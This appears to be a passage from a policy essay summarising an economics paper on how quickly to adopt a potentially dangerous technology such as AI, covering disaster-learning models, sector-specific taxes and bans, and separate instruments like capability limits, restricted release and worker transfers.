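The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, *h* is the current yearly risk of a disaster, and the bracket is what society loses if the sector is stuck. The bracket's first term is the value of the old technology's future output. The second term is the damage beyond what the new technology produces, where δ is the damage as a multiple of output. The old technology improves at rate *g*ₒ and the new one at rate *g*ₙ, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

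The longer people go without a possible disaster, the more confident they become that it won't happen. In the paper's numerical example, the disaster has an initial probability of 20% and, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The example also assumes damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being stuck. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves output 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

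If the advantage is 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities and because waiting gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

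These timescales depend heavily on assumed numbers, and the paper urges caution. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, a few sectors should adopt it early as an experiment. The model is about adoption, so it does not cover an AI that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

Its results on regulation are more useful for choosing instruments. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The ideal correction taxes each sector in proportion to η and to the damage that its firms don't bear. If two otherwise identical sectors had a 50% and a 5% chance of being stuck, the first should pay ten times as much tax.

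A single tax for every sector slows adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first, which is a problem when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. AI-written disinformation, for example, might do serious damage to democracy while making money for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt the technology despite the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government can do better by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. In general, combining the ban with a tax works better than either alone, because the ban changes the order of adoption and the tax changes its speed.

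One overall pace for AI has the same weakness as the single tax. It holds back a cancer drug along with a hacking tool. Governments would do better to choose a separate instrument for each main problem:

- **Capability limits** would serve evaluators and alignment researchers, because an AI can cause harm inside a company before anyone else uses it.
- **Restricted release** would serve cyber and biological defence, by giving defenders access to a dangerous ability before attackers get it.
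- **Sector rules** would serve courts and licensing boards, for example by delaying tools that make convincing fake evidence without affecting other AI.
- **Transfers** would serve workers, who need income for longer than any plausible slowdown would last.

These instruments overlap somewhat. A limit on capability also gives defenders more time, and an unreleased model doesn't displace workers outside the company that built it. The overlap is useful when a government doesn't know how well each instrument works. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that under such uncertainty, using several instruments is generally best, even for a single target. This is a good reason to combine restricted release with stockpiles and DNA screening instead of relying on one of them.

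A single pace does have practical advantages. Inspectors could check one limit on training more easily than hundreds of rules for particular uses, and rival countries might agree on it more easily. Restricted release also fails once a comparable open-weight model appears, so the limit on capability may have to be stricter for abilities that developers cannot contain.

Most of the separate instruments also need a legislature. Companies can limit their own models and restrict who uses them, but they can't tax automation, fund wage insurance nationwide or change the rules of evidence. If legislatures don't act, a general slowdown may be the only instrument left for several problems. The best pace would then be slower than evaluators alone would need. Passing a law on compensation or restricted release could allow AI to advance faster without making people less safe.
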